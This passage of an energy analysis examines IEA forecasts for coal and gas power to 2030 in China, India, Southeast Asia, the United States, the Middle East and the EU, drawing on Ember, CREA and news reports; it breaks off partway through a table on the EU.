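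Coal output rose in the first half of 2026 because wind and solar grew too slowly. Their combined output rose by about 106 TWh (9.3%) to 1,250 TWh, less than half the pace that the IEA's forecast requires, although their capacity at the end of June was 16.8% higher than a year before. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, blames curtailment, new coal plants and a market that still favours coal. Higher curtailment seems to explain less than half of the gap between capacity growth and output growth. Weaker winds or sunshine may explain some of the rest.

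In the third quarter, however, coal output fell by 3.3%, while solar, wind and nuclear output rose by 110 TWh, more than twice the growth in demand. China Daily reports monthly falls in coal output of 4.0% in July, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September. Curtailment eased, but demand also grew by about 2% at most, partly because of mild weather. The forecast of 5.5% demand growth for the year now looks too high, since growth would have to average almost 7% in the other three quarters to reach it.

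In the first nine months of 2026, coal met 4.4% of the growth in electricity consumption, so its output was slightly higher than a year earlier. A fall of around 1% in the fourth quarter would probably make 2026 a second year of decline. But wind and solar seem likely to add closer to 300 TWh than 490 TWh over the year, so if the plateau holds, it will be partly because demand growth slowed.

### Faster decline or rebound

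Some analysts expect coal to decline faster than the IEA does. Greenpeace (2026) argues that wind and solar could easily reach 33% of China's electricity by 2028 if the government supports rooftop solar and storage. The official target is 30% by 2030. Greenpeace's figure is close to the IEA's forecast, which has wind and solar rising from 22% in 2025 to 37% in 2030, or about 31% in 2028 if the share rises steadily. Myllyvirta relies more on the balance between supply and demand. He called the 2025 fall in coal power a sign of things to come, and in November he judged that growth in clean power would probably exceed growth in China's total energy demand in 2026. Sun Chuanwang, an economist at Xiamen University, also expects total coal use to fall in 2026 (Chu, 2026, *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time*).

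Other analysts, cited in Reuters' *China generates less than half of its electricity from coal* (2026), said in July that China might burn more coal in 2026 than in 2025, as electric cars, data centres and export industries raised demand. The weak third quarter has made an increase less likely in 2026, but it is still possible in later years. Myllyvirta says the outlook depends partly on how the government responds to slower economic growth. A large stimulus for industry could bring back the demand growth of 2024, and China has plenty of idle coal plants to meet it.

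The case for a rebound in any single year seems fairly strong, because demand growth has moved by two percentage points from one year to the next and the forecast margin is only about half a point. The case for a return to the sustained growth of 2018 to 2024 is much weaker. At 3.9% a year, coal output would rise by about 225 TWh annually. If demand grew by 4.9% a year, low-emissions sources would then have to add only about half as much each year as they did in 2025. Wind and solar growth slowed that much for a few months in the first half of 2026, but it would stay that slow until 2030 only if construction suffered a lasting collapse or curtailment kept getting worse.

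## India and Southeast Asia: coal still grows to 2030

Coal-fired output fell in both India and China in 2025, the first time in five decades that both had dropped in the same year. The IEA expects China's output to stay near a plateau, but it treats India's fall as temporary. It forecasts that coal generation will grow by about 2.5% a year in India and by 4% a year in Southeast Asia.

India generated about 1,480 TWh from coal in 2025, according to Ember's data, roughly a quarter of China's coal generation. Growth of 2.5% a year would add about 195 TWh by 2030, and the IEA's figures for Southeast Asia imply about 150 TWh more. Declines elsewhere in the Asia Pacific region would offset nearly all of this growth. The IEA expects coal generation in Korea to fall by more than 8.5% a year and coal's share of Australian generation to fall from 44% to 27%.

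### Why India's coal output fell in 2025

| India | Change in 2025, IEA | Change in 2025, Ember | Average annual growth to 2030, IEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | +1.4% | +49 TWh (+2.4%) | 6.4% |
| All renewables | +82 TWh (+20%) | +98 TWh (+24%) | not stated |
| Solar | +33 TWh (+24%) | +53 TWh (+37%) | 24% |
| Wind | +28% | +22 TWh (+28%) | 8.2% |
| Hydropower | +14% | +21 TWh (+14%) | not stated |
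| Coal | −3.2% | −44 TWh (−2.9%) | about 2.5% |

Both organisations call the rise in renewables a record, but Ember's figure is 16 TWh higher. Rooftop solar explains the difference. Fulghum and colleagues add 22 TWh for rooftop and other small systems, which they estimate from capacity, and the two figures for solar growth differ by a similar amount, 20 TWh.

Rooftop solar probably also explains the gap in demand growth, because a count that omits the panels also omits the electricity households use directly from them. Without the 22 TWh, Ember's demand growth would be about 1.3%, almost the same as the IEA's. The choice of count hardly affects coal, which fell by around 3% in both.

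Growth of 1.4% was India's weakest since at least 1972, apart from the pandemic year of 2020. Industry slowed, and the weather also had a large effect. The summer monsoon arrived about nine days earlier than its ten-year average. Rain cools the air, so people use their air conditioners less. It also waters the fields, so farmers pump less groundwater, and it fills hydropower reservoirs.

The effect is clear in western India. In February and March 2025, average load there at 11 am was more than 6 GW, or 9%, higher than a year earlier, but in May and June, load at 3 pm was 7 GW, or 10%, lower. The economy can't have changed enough in three months to explain that swing.

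Electricity demand in India has also become more sensitive to the weather. In Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, the IEA finds that one extra degree Celsius adds five times as much to peak load as it did in 2017, because many more people own air conditioners. Heavy rain of one millimetre an hour now cuts the state's daily peak by nearly 5.5 GW, compared with less than 1 GW in 2017, because farmers have switched to electric pumps. Coal use therefore depends more on the monsoon than it used to, falling when the rains are good and rising when they are poor.

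### How much of the fall was weather

Myllyvirta compares 2025 with the 2019–2024 trend and attributes 44% of the reduction in coal and gas generation to faster growth in clean energy, 36% to milder weather and 20% to slower underlying growth in demand. The clean-energy share probably includes the extra hydropower, which came mostly from the rain, so the lasting part of the reduction is likely to be less than 44%.

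Fulghum and colleagues at Ember calculate that milder temperatures in 2025 reduced demand by 32 TWh compared with 2024, and hydropower rose by 21 TWh. Together these changes total 53 TWh, about the same as the 52 TWh fall in fossil generation. By these figures, fossil generation would have been roughly flat if 2025 had been as hot as 2024 and hydropower had not grown.

That sum somewhat overstates the role of the weather. 2024 was India's hottest year on record, so electricity demand would have been lower in a normal year, and the country added 4 GW of hydropower capacity in 2025. Still, it seems about right that new wind and solar farms stopped fossil generation from growing and that the weather made it fall.

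### Why the IEA expects coal to grow again

The IEA expects solar output in India to nearly triple by 2030, adding more than 300 TWh and raising solar's share of generation to almost 18%. It forecasts that solar will meet only about half of the additional demand, with coal meeting a quarter and wind, hydropower, gas and new reactors meeting the rest.

These shares imply that demand grows by at least 120 TWh a year and that sources other than coal supply about 90 TWh of that. CREA estimates that the clean capacity India added in 2025 will generate 90 TWh a year, according to Indian PSU's *India’s Power Sector Nears a Turning Point in Energy Transition*. The IEA's forecast is therefore close to what would happen if India kept adding clean capacity at its 2025 rate and coal plants supplied the remaining 30 to 40 TWh or so a year. Over the past decade, coal generation in India grew by an average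 of 47 TWh a year.

Coal's share of India's generation falls from around 70% to 60% because total generation grows by about a third while coal output grows by about an eighth. The IEA gives coal growth as about 2.5% a year in its supply chapter and 2.3% in its chapter on India, a difference of about 15 TWh in 2030.

Evening demand is a large part of the problem, because India has few batteries to store solar output for use after sunset. *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* (Sivalingam, 2026) puts operating battery storage at 9.1 GWh. Charged and discharged once a day, these batteries would shift about 3 TWh a year from midday to the evening. Government bodies and utilities have issued tenders for some 290 GWh of batteries and pumped hydropower. If developers built all of it, it could shift about 100 TWh a year, but many tenders never lead to a finished project.

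State electricity distributors also continue to sign long-term contracts with coal generators. Developers had 44 GW of coal capacity under construction in August 2026, but nearly 40 GW of it was less than half complete, so many of these plants will generate little electricity before the last years of the forecast.

Existing coal plants also limit solar generation, as they do in China. Most Indian plants cannot run below about 55% of full power, according to CREA's *India power sector review 2025*, so grid operators curtail solar and wind to make room for them. Contracts also commit distributors to coal power even when cheaper renewable electricity is available.

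### Will India take China's place?

Ember argues that India will not replace China as the main source of growth in fossil generation. China added 1,145 TWh of fossil generation between 2018 and 2025, more than four times as much as India. Fossil generation outside China fell slightly over the same period.

Fulghum and colleagues compare India today with China in 2010, when China had a similar income per person of about 10,000 international dollars, which are adjusted for price differences. Solar power cost nearly ten times as much then. India already generates 205 kilowatt-hours of wind and solar electricity per person, compared with China's 37 in 2010. India also uses less than half as much electricity per person as China did, because services make up more of its economy. Fulghum and colleagues conclude that India's coal generation will peak at less than a third of China's 2024 level.

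The IEA's forecast is consistent with that conclusion. If India's coal-fired output grows by 2.5% a year, it will reach about 1,675 TWh in 2030, or 29% of China's 2024 level, and would not pass one third until about 2036. India's forecast increase of about 40 TWh a year is a quarter of the average annual increase in China's fossil generation from 2018 to 2025.

But India matters more to the world total than the comparison with China suggests. The IEA expects fossil generation worldwide to rise by only about 120 TWh over the five years, less than the increase it expects from India's coal plants, so if India's coal output stayed flat, world fossil generation would fall. Ember's argument also relies on fossil generation continuing to decline in richer countries, where declines have offset growth in India and Indonesia since 2018.

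CREA goes further than Ember, arguing that if India meets its target of 500 GW of non-fossil capacity by 2030, coal generation will have no room to grow, even if demand picks up. India had about 305 GW of such capacity in August 2026, so it must add roughly 45 GW a year to reach the target. It added about 50 GW of renewables, excluding large dams, in the year to August, although only 7 GW came in the last quarter Sivalingam covers.

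The IEA expects India to add almost 300 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2030, which would bring the total to about 500 GW or more. Its disagreement with CREA is therefore probably more about how fast demand grows and how much electricity each new gigawatt produces than about how much capacity India builds.

Demand growth could easily determine whether India's coal generation rises. Each percentage point of annual growth adds about 20 TWh of demand. Ember puts average growth from 2015 to 2024 at 4.9% a year. If demand grew at that rate instead of the IEA's 6.4%, it would rise by about 30 TWh less each year, and most or all of the growth in coal generation would disappear.

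Recent experience gives CREA's view some support. According to Carbon Brief's *India's power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026), India's coal generation did not grow between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, the first time in more than 50 years that it had gone two years without growing while overall demand rose. Clean energy met all of the growth in demand. However, demand rose by only 7% over the two years, about half the rate in the IEA's forecast, and the comparison starts from the hot first half of 2024, which favours a finding of no growth.

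### The rebound in 2026

In its July update, the IEA (2026) forecast that India's electricity demand would grow by 7% in 2026, close to the 6.9% in the February report. It warned that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, could raise demand for cooling and reduce hydropower. El Niño brought weak rains to India, and coal output rose sharply in the second half of the year.

Sivalingam reports that coal and lignite plants generated 351 TWh from July to September, 12.5% more than a year earlier. Total generation rose by 11% and hydropower fell by 20%. Peak demand reached 270 GW on 16 July, above the 2025 peak of 241 GW. Coal rebounded even though solar output grew by 39%.

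Coal output rose by 39 TWh in those three months. The fall in hydropower accounts for about 15 TWh of that. If total generation had grown by 6.4%, the rate at which the IEA expects demand to grow, instead of 11%, India would have needed about 22 TWh less. With that slower growth and steady hydropower, coal output would have risen by only about 2 TWh. July to September are the windiest months of the year in much of India, so the same calculation for other seasons would probably give a larger rise in coal output.

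The rise in coal use strained coal supplies. By 1 October, 85 plants had less than a quarter of the coal stocks they are supposed to hold. Curtailing solar and wind made the strain slightly worse, but the 1.8 TWh India curtailed in July and August was small compared with the increase in coal generation.

Coal generation rose by 11.2% in November, its eighth monthly increase in a row, according to Reuters calculations in Business Standard's *Coal-fired power generation rises for eighth month in November* (2026). Hydropower fell by 23.5%, and manufacturing grew at its fastest rate in nine months. Pankaj Agarwal, the top civil servant in the power ministry, said that in some months the system had "barely" met evening demand.

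India's coal-fired generation will probably be 6% or 7% higher in 2026 than in 2025. This estimate assumes that October and December resemble November, and that coal-fired generation in the first half of the year rose about as fast as the power sector's emissions, which grew by 2.3%. Generation would then be about 3% higher than in 2024. The fall in 2025 looks temporary, as the IEA said, but the average increase over the two years would be 1.5% a year, which is slower than the IEA forecasts to 2030.

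A single year's result is weak evidence of the trend. In mid-2025 the IEA expected coal output in India to rise by 0.5% that year and by 1.6% in 2026, according to Power Peak Digest. The 2025 forecast was almost four percentage points too high, and the 2026 forecast now looks about five points too low.

### Southeast Asia's reliance on coal and gas

The IEA expects Southeast Asia to meet most of its new electricity demand to 2030 with coal and gas rather than clean power. Demand grows by 5.3% a year, with coal meeting more than 35% of the increase, gas close to 35% and solar only 15%, or 65 TWh. Wind and solar together rise from about 4.5% of generation to 9%, well below the 14% that India reached in 2025.

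Coal plants supplied almost half of the region's electricity in 2025, and their output grew by 3.1% even though mild weather held demand growth to nearly 3%. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that the region's coal use will rise again in 2026, mainly at power plants in Indonesia and Viet Nam. Coal use in Malaysia and the Philippines stays broadly stable because their plants already run close to their limits.

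Indonesia accounts for 38% of the region's additional demand to 2030. Coal generates 70% of its electricity, and the IEA expects that to fall only to 67%. Coal-fired generation would grow by 4.8% a year and supply nearly 60% of the increase in total generation. Solar output would grow about tenfold by 2030, but from such a low base that the share of all renewables would rise only from 15% to 17%.

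Much of Indonesia's coal power comes from captive plants, which nickel, cement and aluminium producers build for their own use. Nickel smelters need electricity day and night, often in places the main grids serve poorly. The national utility's power development plan adds only 4 GW of coal capacity by 2030, against 16.9 GW of renewables, but the utility has little control over captive plants.

Indonesia's government has also announced a 100 GW solar programme, most of it in villages and paired with batteries. At typical output for the tropics, 100 GW would generate around 130 TWh a year, twice the growth in solar output that the IEA expects in all of Southeast Asia by 2030. The IEA cites technical, financial and supply-chain difficulties, and its forecast allows for only a small part of the programme to be running by 2030.

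Viet Nam, which accounts for 26% of the region's additional demand, relies much more on wind and solar. The IEA expects them to meet about 42% of the country's demand growth, with coal and gas sharing the rest about equally. (The share of wind and solar is above 50% in one of the chapter's headings, but 42% fits better with the chapter's 29% figure for gas.) Wind output grows by 24% a year and solar by around 15%.

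The forecast for coal in Viet Nam is less clear. The IEA expects coal's share to stay similar to its 2025 level of about 45%. But if coal plants supplied only 29% of the growth, their share would fall to about 41%, though coal output would rise in either case.

### What holds solar back

Fulghum and colleagues find that almost all the countries where fossil generation is growing fastest produce less solar electricity per person than the world average. Most of these countries are sunny, so lack of sunshine is not the obstacle.

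Existing coal plants are a bigger obstacle. Many in Southeast Asia are less than 20 years old and could run for decades more. Their owners often have long-term contracts under which the utility pays for a plant's availability whether or not it uses the electricity. If the utility buys solar power instead, it saves only the cost of the coal. A new solar farm can therefore be cheaper than a new coal plant and still cost the utility more than running an old one.

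Grids and the rules for using them also limit renewables. Indonesia's main grids are on separate islands, so one island cannot easily use another's surplus. In 2024 the government stopped crediting owners of rooftop panels for the electricity they send to the grid and set quotas for new systems. Viet Nam built most of its solar capacity in a rush before generous fixed prices expired at the end of 2020. Power lines in the sunniest provinces could not carry all the output, and construction then slowed sharply. The country's solar output fell by 5% in 2025.

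Solar can grow quickly when customers install it themselves. In Pakistan, electricity demand rose by an average of 4.5% a year from 2022 to 2025 while fossil generation fell, largely because homes and businesses installed their own panels. They could do this without waiting for a utility to finish paying for its coal plants. In Indonesia, quotas restrict such installations for customers who want to stay connected to the grid.

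## Gas growth in the United States, the Middle East and Asia

The IEA forecasts that gas-fired output worldwide will grow by 2.6% a year, almost twice the rate of the past five years. Three regions would each add more than 300 TWh, and output would fall only in Europe. The output figures and growth rates in the table below come from the annex to *Electricity 2026*, and the changes and shares are calculated from them.

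| Region | Gas, 2025 (TWh) | Gas, 2030 (TWh) | Change (TWh) | Average annual growth | Gas share of generation, 2025 | Gas share, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 1,523 | 1,867 | +344 | 4.1% | 9% | 9% |
| Americas | 2,416 | 2,738 | +322 | 2.5% | 34% | 35% |
| Middle East | 1,106 | 1,413 | +307 | 5.0% | 69% | 77% |
| Eurasia | 669 | 756 | +87 | 2.5% | 44% | 46% |
| Africa | 394 | 448 | +54 | 2.6% | 41% | 39% |
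| Europe | 696 | 509 | −187 | −6.1% | 18% | 12% |
| World | 6,805 | 7,731 | +926 | 2.6% | 21% | 20% |

The IEA attributes the growth in gas-fired generation mainly to rising electricity demand in the United States and a switch from oil to gas in the Middle East. Asia Pacific adds slightly more gas-fired generation than either, but its growth is spread over many countries, and gas supplies only about 8% of the region's new electricity. Gas supplies 45% of new electricity in the Americas, and in the Middle East gas-fired output grows by more than total generation.

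### Why American coal plants ran more in 2025

Coal-fired output in the United States rose by 13% in 2025, after falling by almost 3% in 2024, while gas-fired output fell by 3.6%. The IEA says this happened because gas cost more than in 2024, electricity demand was strong, and few coal plants closed.

The IEA's percentages imply that the United States generated about 4,500 TWh in 2025. According to the IEA's April review, gas supplied 40% of that, down from 42% in 2024, and coal supplied 17%, up from 16%. By these figures, gas output fell by nearly 70 TWh and coal output rose by about 90 TWh.

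Demand also rose by about 90 TWh, partly because a colder winter increased heating. But renewable output grew by almost as much, with solar alone adding 70 TWh. Most of the extra coal power therefore replaced gas, which points to fuel prices as the main cause. Strong demand also contributed, because without it the extra renewable output would have displaced fossil fuels.

Fuel prices have this effect because grid operators generally run the plants with the lowest running costs first, and fuel is most of the running cost of coal and gas plants. The fuel cost of a megawatt-hour (MWh, a thousand kilowatt-hours) of electricity is the price of the fuel per MWh of heat divided by the plant's efficiency, which is the share of the heat it turns into electricity.

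If coal costs $8 per MWh of heat and a coal plant is one-third efficient, its fuel costs $24 per MWh of electricity. Efficiency varies more among gas plants. The best combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, are about 60% efficient, while older designs may be only 40% efficient. The table shows what happens to three gas plants when the price of gas rises from $9 to $14 per MWh of heat, or from about $2.60 to $4.10 per million British thermal units, the unit used in US gas trading. These are round numbers for illustration, not actual prices for 2024 and 2025.

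| Plant | Efficiency | Fuel cost per MWh of electricity, gas at $9 | Fuel cost, gas at $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plant | 60% | $15.00 | $23.30 |
| Average gas plant | 50% | $18.00 | $28.00 |
| Old gas plant | 40% | $22.50 | $35.00 |
| Coal plant | 33% | $24.00 | $24.00 |

All three gas plants are cheaper to run than the coal plant when gas is at $9, but only the newest one is at $14. The average gas plant is one and a half times as efficient as the coal plant, so it remains cheaper to run until gas costs more than one and a half times as much as coal for the same amount of heat, which happens above $12.

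Each gas plant has its own break-even price, so a rise in the gas price shifts output to coal gradually, and only where coal plants are idle. Operators also have other costs, such as maintenance and starting a cold coal plant, so the switch is less exact than in the table.

Delayed closures probably raised coal output less than gas prices did in 2025. Earlier plans would have closed 15 GW of American coal plants that year. The projection later dropped to 6.2 GW, and by November owners had retired less than 1 GW. If the full 15 GW had closed halfway through the year, and those plants would otherwise have run half the time, coal output would have been about 33 TWh lower. That is roughly a third of the increase, and it assumes no other coal plant would have run more to compensate.

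### What the American forecast depends on

The IEA expects gas-fired output in the United States to grow by 3% a year to 2030, up from 2.1% over the previous five years, while coal falls by 6.3% a year. The 2025 levels and the changes in the table below are estimates based on the IEA's shares and growth rates, so the changes do not add up exactly to the 430 TWh increase it expects in total generation.

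| United States | Output in 2025 (TWh) | Average annual growth to 2030, IEA | Change to 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | about 1,800 | 3% | about +290 |
| Solar | about 340 | 10% | about +205 |
| Wind | about 450 | 4% | about +100 |
| Nuclear | about 810 | 0.3% | about +10 |
| Coal | about 765 | −6.3% | about −210 |

Renewables and nuclear power together grow by around 350 TWh in this forecast, about four fifths of the rise in total generation. Gas plants supply the remaining 80 TWh or so and also replace the 210 TWh that coal plants stop producing. Almost three quarters of the growth in American gas generation therefore depends on coal plants running less, although the IEA attributes that growth to rising demand.

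Coal's decline depends on plant closures. If the plants that close would otherwise have run half the time, removing 210 TWh of coal generation by 2030 would require closing about 48 GW, or nearly 10 GW a year. Owners retired less than a tenth of that in the first eleven months of 2025.

Coal output could still fall without many plant closures if gas became cheaper, because generators would then reverse their 2025 switch from gas to coal. A full reversal would cut coal output by about 90 TWh, well under half of the forecast decline.

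If US coal-fired generation stayed at its 2025 level and gas plants generated less to match, global gas-fired generation would rise by about 715 TWh by 2030 instead of 926 TWh, and coal-fired generation would fall by about 265 TWh instead of 476 TWh.

Solar is the other large uncertainty. It generated more than 7% of American electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects its share to reach 10% in 2028 and 11% in 2030, when solar output would be close to coal's. The agency forecasts that developers will add almost 250 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2030, 83% of it solar. That is nearly 50% less than it forecast a year earlier, before the government issued several executive orders and Congress began phasing out tax credits for wind and solar farms.

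Even after that cut, the forecast for solar output looks cautious. The capacity figures imply about 205 GW of new solar. At a modest 1.5 TWh a year per gigawatt, the new panels would eventually generate about 310 TWh a year, but the IEA's growth rate implies an increase of only 205 TWh. Panels installed late in 2030 will add little to that year's total, and grid operators will curtail some output, but these factors probably do not explain the whole difference. If solar did add 100 TWh more, gas output would probably grow by about a third less, unless the extra solar displaced coal instead.

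### Federal orders to keep coal plants open

The US government has slowed coal plant closures partly through emergency orders. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order power plants to operate during an emergency, and the Department of Energy has used it to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. The orders expire after about three months, but the department can issue new ones.

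The longest-running case is the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close it in 2025 and had spent several years arranging to replace it. The state regulator and the regional grid operator had both approved the plan, finding that the replacement sources would be reliable, cheaper and less polluting. The department intervened shortly before the closing date.

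Michigan, other states and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) on 11 September 2026. All three judges found that the department had exceeded its authority, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026). The court said the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

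The plant is still open. After the court struck down an earlier order, the department issued a seventh on 13 November to keep it running. Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Environmental groups are considering another challenge. The ruling should make later orders easier to contest, but each order lasts only three months, so a case that takes more than a year to decide cannot by itself stop the department from issuing new ones.

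The department has also announced orders for plants in Indiana (*Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026) and Colorado (*Trump Administration Mitigates Blackout Risks by Keeping Colorado Coal Plant Online*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 it told the Orlando Utilities Commission in Florida to keep Unit 1 of the Stanton Energy Center available from 1 December to 28 February 2027. The utility had planned to put the unit into an extended shutdown in June 2026.

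The Department of Energy's announcement of the Florida order, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026), cites a winter storm earlier in the year. Stanton Unit 1 generated 66,230 MWh between 31 January and 6 February, an average of nearly 400 megawatts. This is good evidence that the unit was useful in cold weather, but weaker evidence for delaying shutdowns, because the unit was not due to stop until four months after the storm.

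The case for caution about winter supply is reasonable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, found that the country had enough capacity for a normal winter peak in 2025–26 but that a widespread cold snap could cause difficulties. Winter demand is growing fastest where companies are building data centres. Whether keeping a particular old coal plant open is the best response depends on the alternatives available nearby, which the Michigan regulators had examined.

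The department says it saved more than 17 GW of coal capacity from going offline in 2025. The IEA says 15 GW was due to retire that year, so the department may be counting plants with later closing dates. The orders keep plants available, but how much they generate depends largely on demand and the price of gas. A plant that runs only in cold spells adds to reserves without burning much coal.

### Data centres and their electricity

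The IEA expects American electricity demand to grow by about 425 TWh from 2025 to 2030, with data centres accounting for about half, or about 210 TWh. That is equal to a constant load of 24 GW. Air conditioning, heat pumps, and new semiconductor and battery factories make up much of the rest.

Data centres account for much less of the growth worldwide. In 2026, the IEA estimated that they used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. The increase of 515 TWh equals about 9% of the growth in generation forecast in *Electricity 2026*. This comparison is approximate because the 2030 figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, not *Electricity 2026*. About two fifths of the growth in data-centre demand appears to be in the United States.

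Power plants feed a shared grid, so the 290 TWh of gas growth does not show that gas will meet the 210 TWh of American data-centre demand. New solar farms could equally be said to supply that demand while gas replaces coal. The link with gas is stronger at night, because data centres draw power around the clock and other plants or batteries have to supply them when solar output stops. Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear power, but new reactors will supply little of it before 2030.

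Grid connections may slow the growth. A data centre takes one to three years to build, but new grid infrastructure takes five to fifteen. The IEA estimates that data-centre projects totalling at least 150 GW are at an advanced stage in connection queues around the world, and that grid congestion could delay a fifth of planned construction. Running at full power all year, these projects would use more than 1,300 TWh, over twice the forecast increase. Developers will probably cancel some of them, and others will use much less than the capacity requested.

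In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the federal regulator to speed up grid connections for large users. The proposed rule would let a developer submit a data centre and a power plant on the same site for review together, which should shorten the review and reduce the cost of grid upgrades.

### Gas plants for data centres and the shortage of turbines

Some companies already plan gas plants and data centres together. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy won approval in 2025 to build three gas plants, with about 2.3 GW of capacity, largely to supply a data centre for Meta. If they ran 80% of the time, they would generate about 16 TWh a year. Other developers install turbines or engines on their own sites so they can start operating before the grid connection is ready. Small units are usually easier to obtain than large ones, but most burn more gas per kilowatt-hour.

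Turbines for new gas plants are in short supply. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Orders have grown faster than their factories can expand, and by late 2025 buyers of large models commonly faced waits of several years. A developer that has not reserved a turbine may struggle to finish a new plant before 2030.

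The shortage probably threatens the American forecast less than it might seem. The first 70 TWh of growth would only return gas plants to their 2024 output. If new plants running 60% of the time supplied the other 220 TWh, developers would need to build about 42 GW. But existing plants can supply some of that electricity by running more hours, especially at night and in spring and autumn, when many stand idle.

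Running existing gas plants for longer does not help on the coldest or hottest days, when nearly all of them are already in use. A turbine shortage therefore limits peak supply more than annual output. It also gives owners and governments a reason to keep coal plants open, which would hold back gas output when coal is cheaper.

American developers compete for turbines with buyers in the Middle East. In March 2025 Siemens Energy won a $1.6 billion contract to equip two Saudi gas plants totalling 3.6 GW. Qatar plans a 2.4 GW plant for 2028, and Kuwait aims to add 14 GW of capacity by 2031. Kuwait seems most exposed to delays because, at the start of 2026, it had not awarded contracts for several of its plants.

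### From oil to gas in the Middle East

The IEA expects gas-fired output in the Middle East to rise from 1,106 TWh in 2025 to 1,413 TWh in 2030. Over the same period, it expects output from "other non-renewables", nearly all of which is oil in this region, to fall from 359 TWh to 156 TWh.

Total generation in the region grows by 233 TWh, of which renewables supply 128 TWh. That leaves about 105 TWh of new demand for gas plants to meet, on top of the 203 TWh that replaces oil. About two thirds of the growth in gas generation therefore replaces oil, and one third meets new demand.

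The main motive is to free up oil for export. A barrel of crude contains about 1.7 MWh of heat, from which a 35% efficient plant generates about 0.6 MWh of electricity. Replacing 203 TWh of oil-fired generation would therefore save about 340 million barrels a year, or more than 900,000 barrels a day. At $70 a barrel, that oil would be worth about $24 billion a year.

The IEA expects oil's share of Saudi Arabia's electricity generation to fall from 37% to 6% by 2030, while gas reaches 80% and renewables rise from 3% to about 15%. If the country generates the same share of the Middle East's electricity as it consumes, about 31%, its gas-fired output would grow by around 165 TWh, more than half of the region's increase. Its oil-fired output would fall by around 150 TWh, about three quarters of the region's decline.

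The switch depends on how fast Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, can produce gas and deliver it to power plants. The largest new source is the $100 billion Jafurah field, which started up in December 2025 at 450 million cubic feet a day and should reach 2 billion by 2030. At full output, the field could fuel about 110 TWh of generation a year in plants that are 50% efficient. That is two thirds of the extra gas-fired output estimated above, but Saudi Arabia also has other uses for gas.

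Aramco therefore also needs more gas from other fields, and it plans to raise its total gas production by 60% by 2030. It is also expanding the Master Gas System, the network that carries gas around the country. If either project runs late, power plants will probably keep burning oil in the summer, when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak.

Solar could also replace oil, and Saudi Arabia's official plans rely on it far more than the IEA's forecast does. The government aims to have 130 GW of renewable capacity by the end of the decade. The IEA forecasts a 15% renewable share of generation, which implies roughly 85 TWh, or the output of about 40 GW of solar and wind. If the country built much more than that, gas would have less oil left to replace, and gas-fired generation would grow more slowly.

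The outlook for gas varies among the other Gulf states. In Kuwait, which has had blackouts as its old plants struggled to meet demand, the IEA expects gas use for power to rise by 46% by 2030 and oil use to fall by 24%. Renewables meet all the growth in the United Arab Emirates, so gas-fired output there hardly changes. In Oman, gas-fired output falls by about 10% as solar and wind expand.

### Asia's reliance on cheaper LNG

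The Saudi forecast relies on domestic gas, but much of Asia's growth would need imported LNG. LNG usually costs buyers much more than American plants pay for pipeline gas, because the buyers also pay for cooling and shipping it. The IEA bases its Asian forecast on LNG prices falling as new export plants increase supply, but the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz has since put that in doubt.

Southeast Asia accounts for 44% of the growth in Asia Pacific, or about 150 TWh. China adds perhaps 90 TWh at the growth rate the IEA expects. India's gas-fired output grows by 9.7% a year, but from a low base. India and the region's other countries together add about 100 TWh.

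This would be a sharp change from 2025, when gas-fired output in Asia Pacific fell by 0.8%. In China, growth slowed from 7.5% in 2024 to about 2% in 2025 because gas became less competitive with coal and renewables. In India, output rose by 6% in 2024 and then fell by 9% in 2025. These swings suggest that both countries use more gas when it is cheap or when other sources fall short.

LNG would have to become much cheaper to compete with coal on fuel cost alone. At $10 per million British thermal units, LNG costs about $34 per MWh of heat, or $68 per MWh of electricity from a plant that is 50% efficient. If imported coal costs $15 per MWh of heat, fuel for a coal plant that is 40% efficient costs $37.50 per MWh of electricity. The LNG price would have to fall by about 45%, to around $5.50, to match that. These prices are again illustrative, but a moderate fall in the LNG price probably would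 not lead Asian utilities to idle many coal plants.

Gas can still grow because gas plants can raise their output quickly when solar output drops in the evening, and because they can replace oil, which is usually more expensive. The IEA expects generation from other non-renewables in Asia Pacific to fall by 45 TWh by 2030. Some countries also have few alternatives to gas. Singapore got 92% of its electricity from gas in 2025 and has little room for solar farms, so it will probably keep burning about as much gas whatever LNG costs.

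The forecast is therefore most sensitive to LNG prices in China, India and the parts of Southeast Asia that can burn more coal instead. If gas-fired output in Asia Pacific grew at half the forecast rate, it would rise by about 160 TWh by 2030 rather than 344 TWh. World gas-fired output would then grow by an average of 2.1% a year rather than 2.6%.

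## The European Union: falling coal and gas, and a crowded grid

The IEA expects coal-fired and gas-fired output to both fall in the European Union (EU), which it does not forecast for China, India or the United States. For both to fall, renewable output has to grow faster than demand, and the grid has to be able to use it. In 2025 renewable output grew more slowly than demand, and gas-fired output rose by about 8%.

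The 2025 changes in the table below come from the IEA. Solar's growth rate and the shares for nuclear, gas and coal are estimates based on the IEA's figures.

| European Union | Change in 2025 | Average annual growth to 2030 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All renewables | about +1% | about 8% | 48% | 63% |
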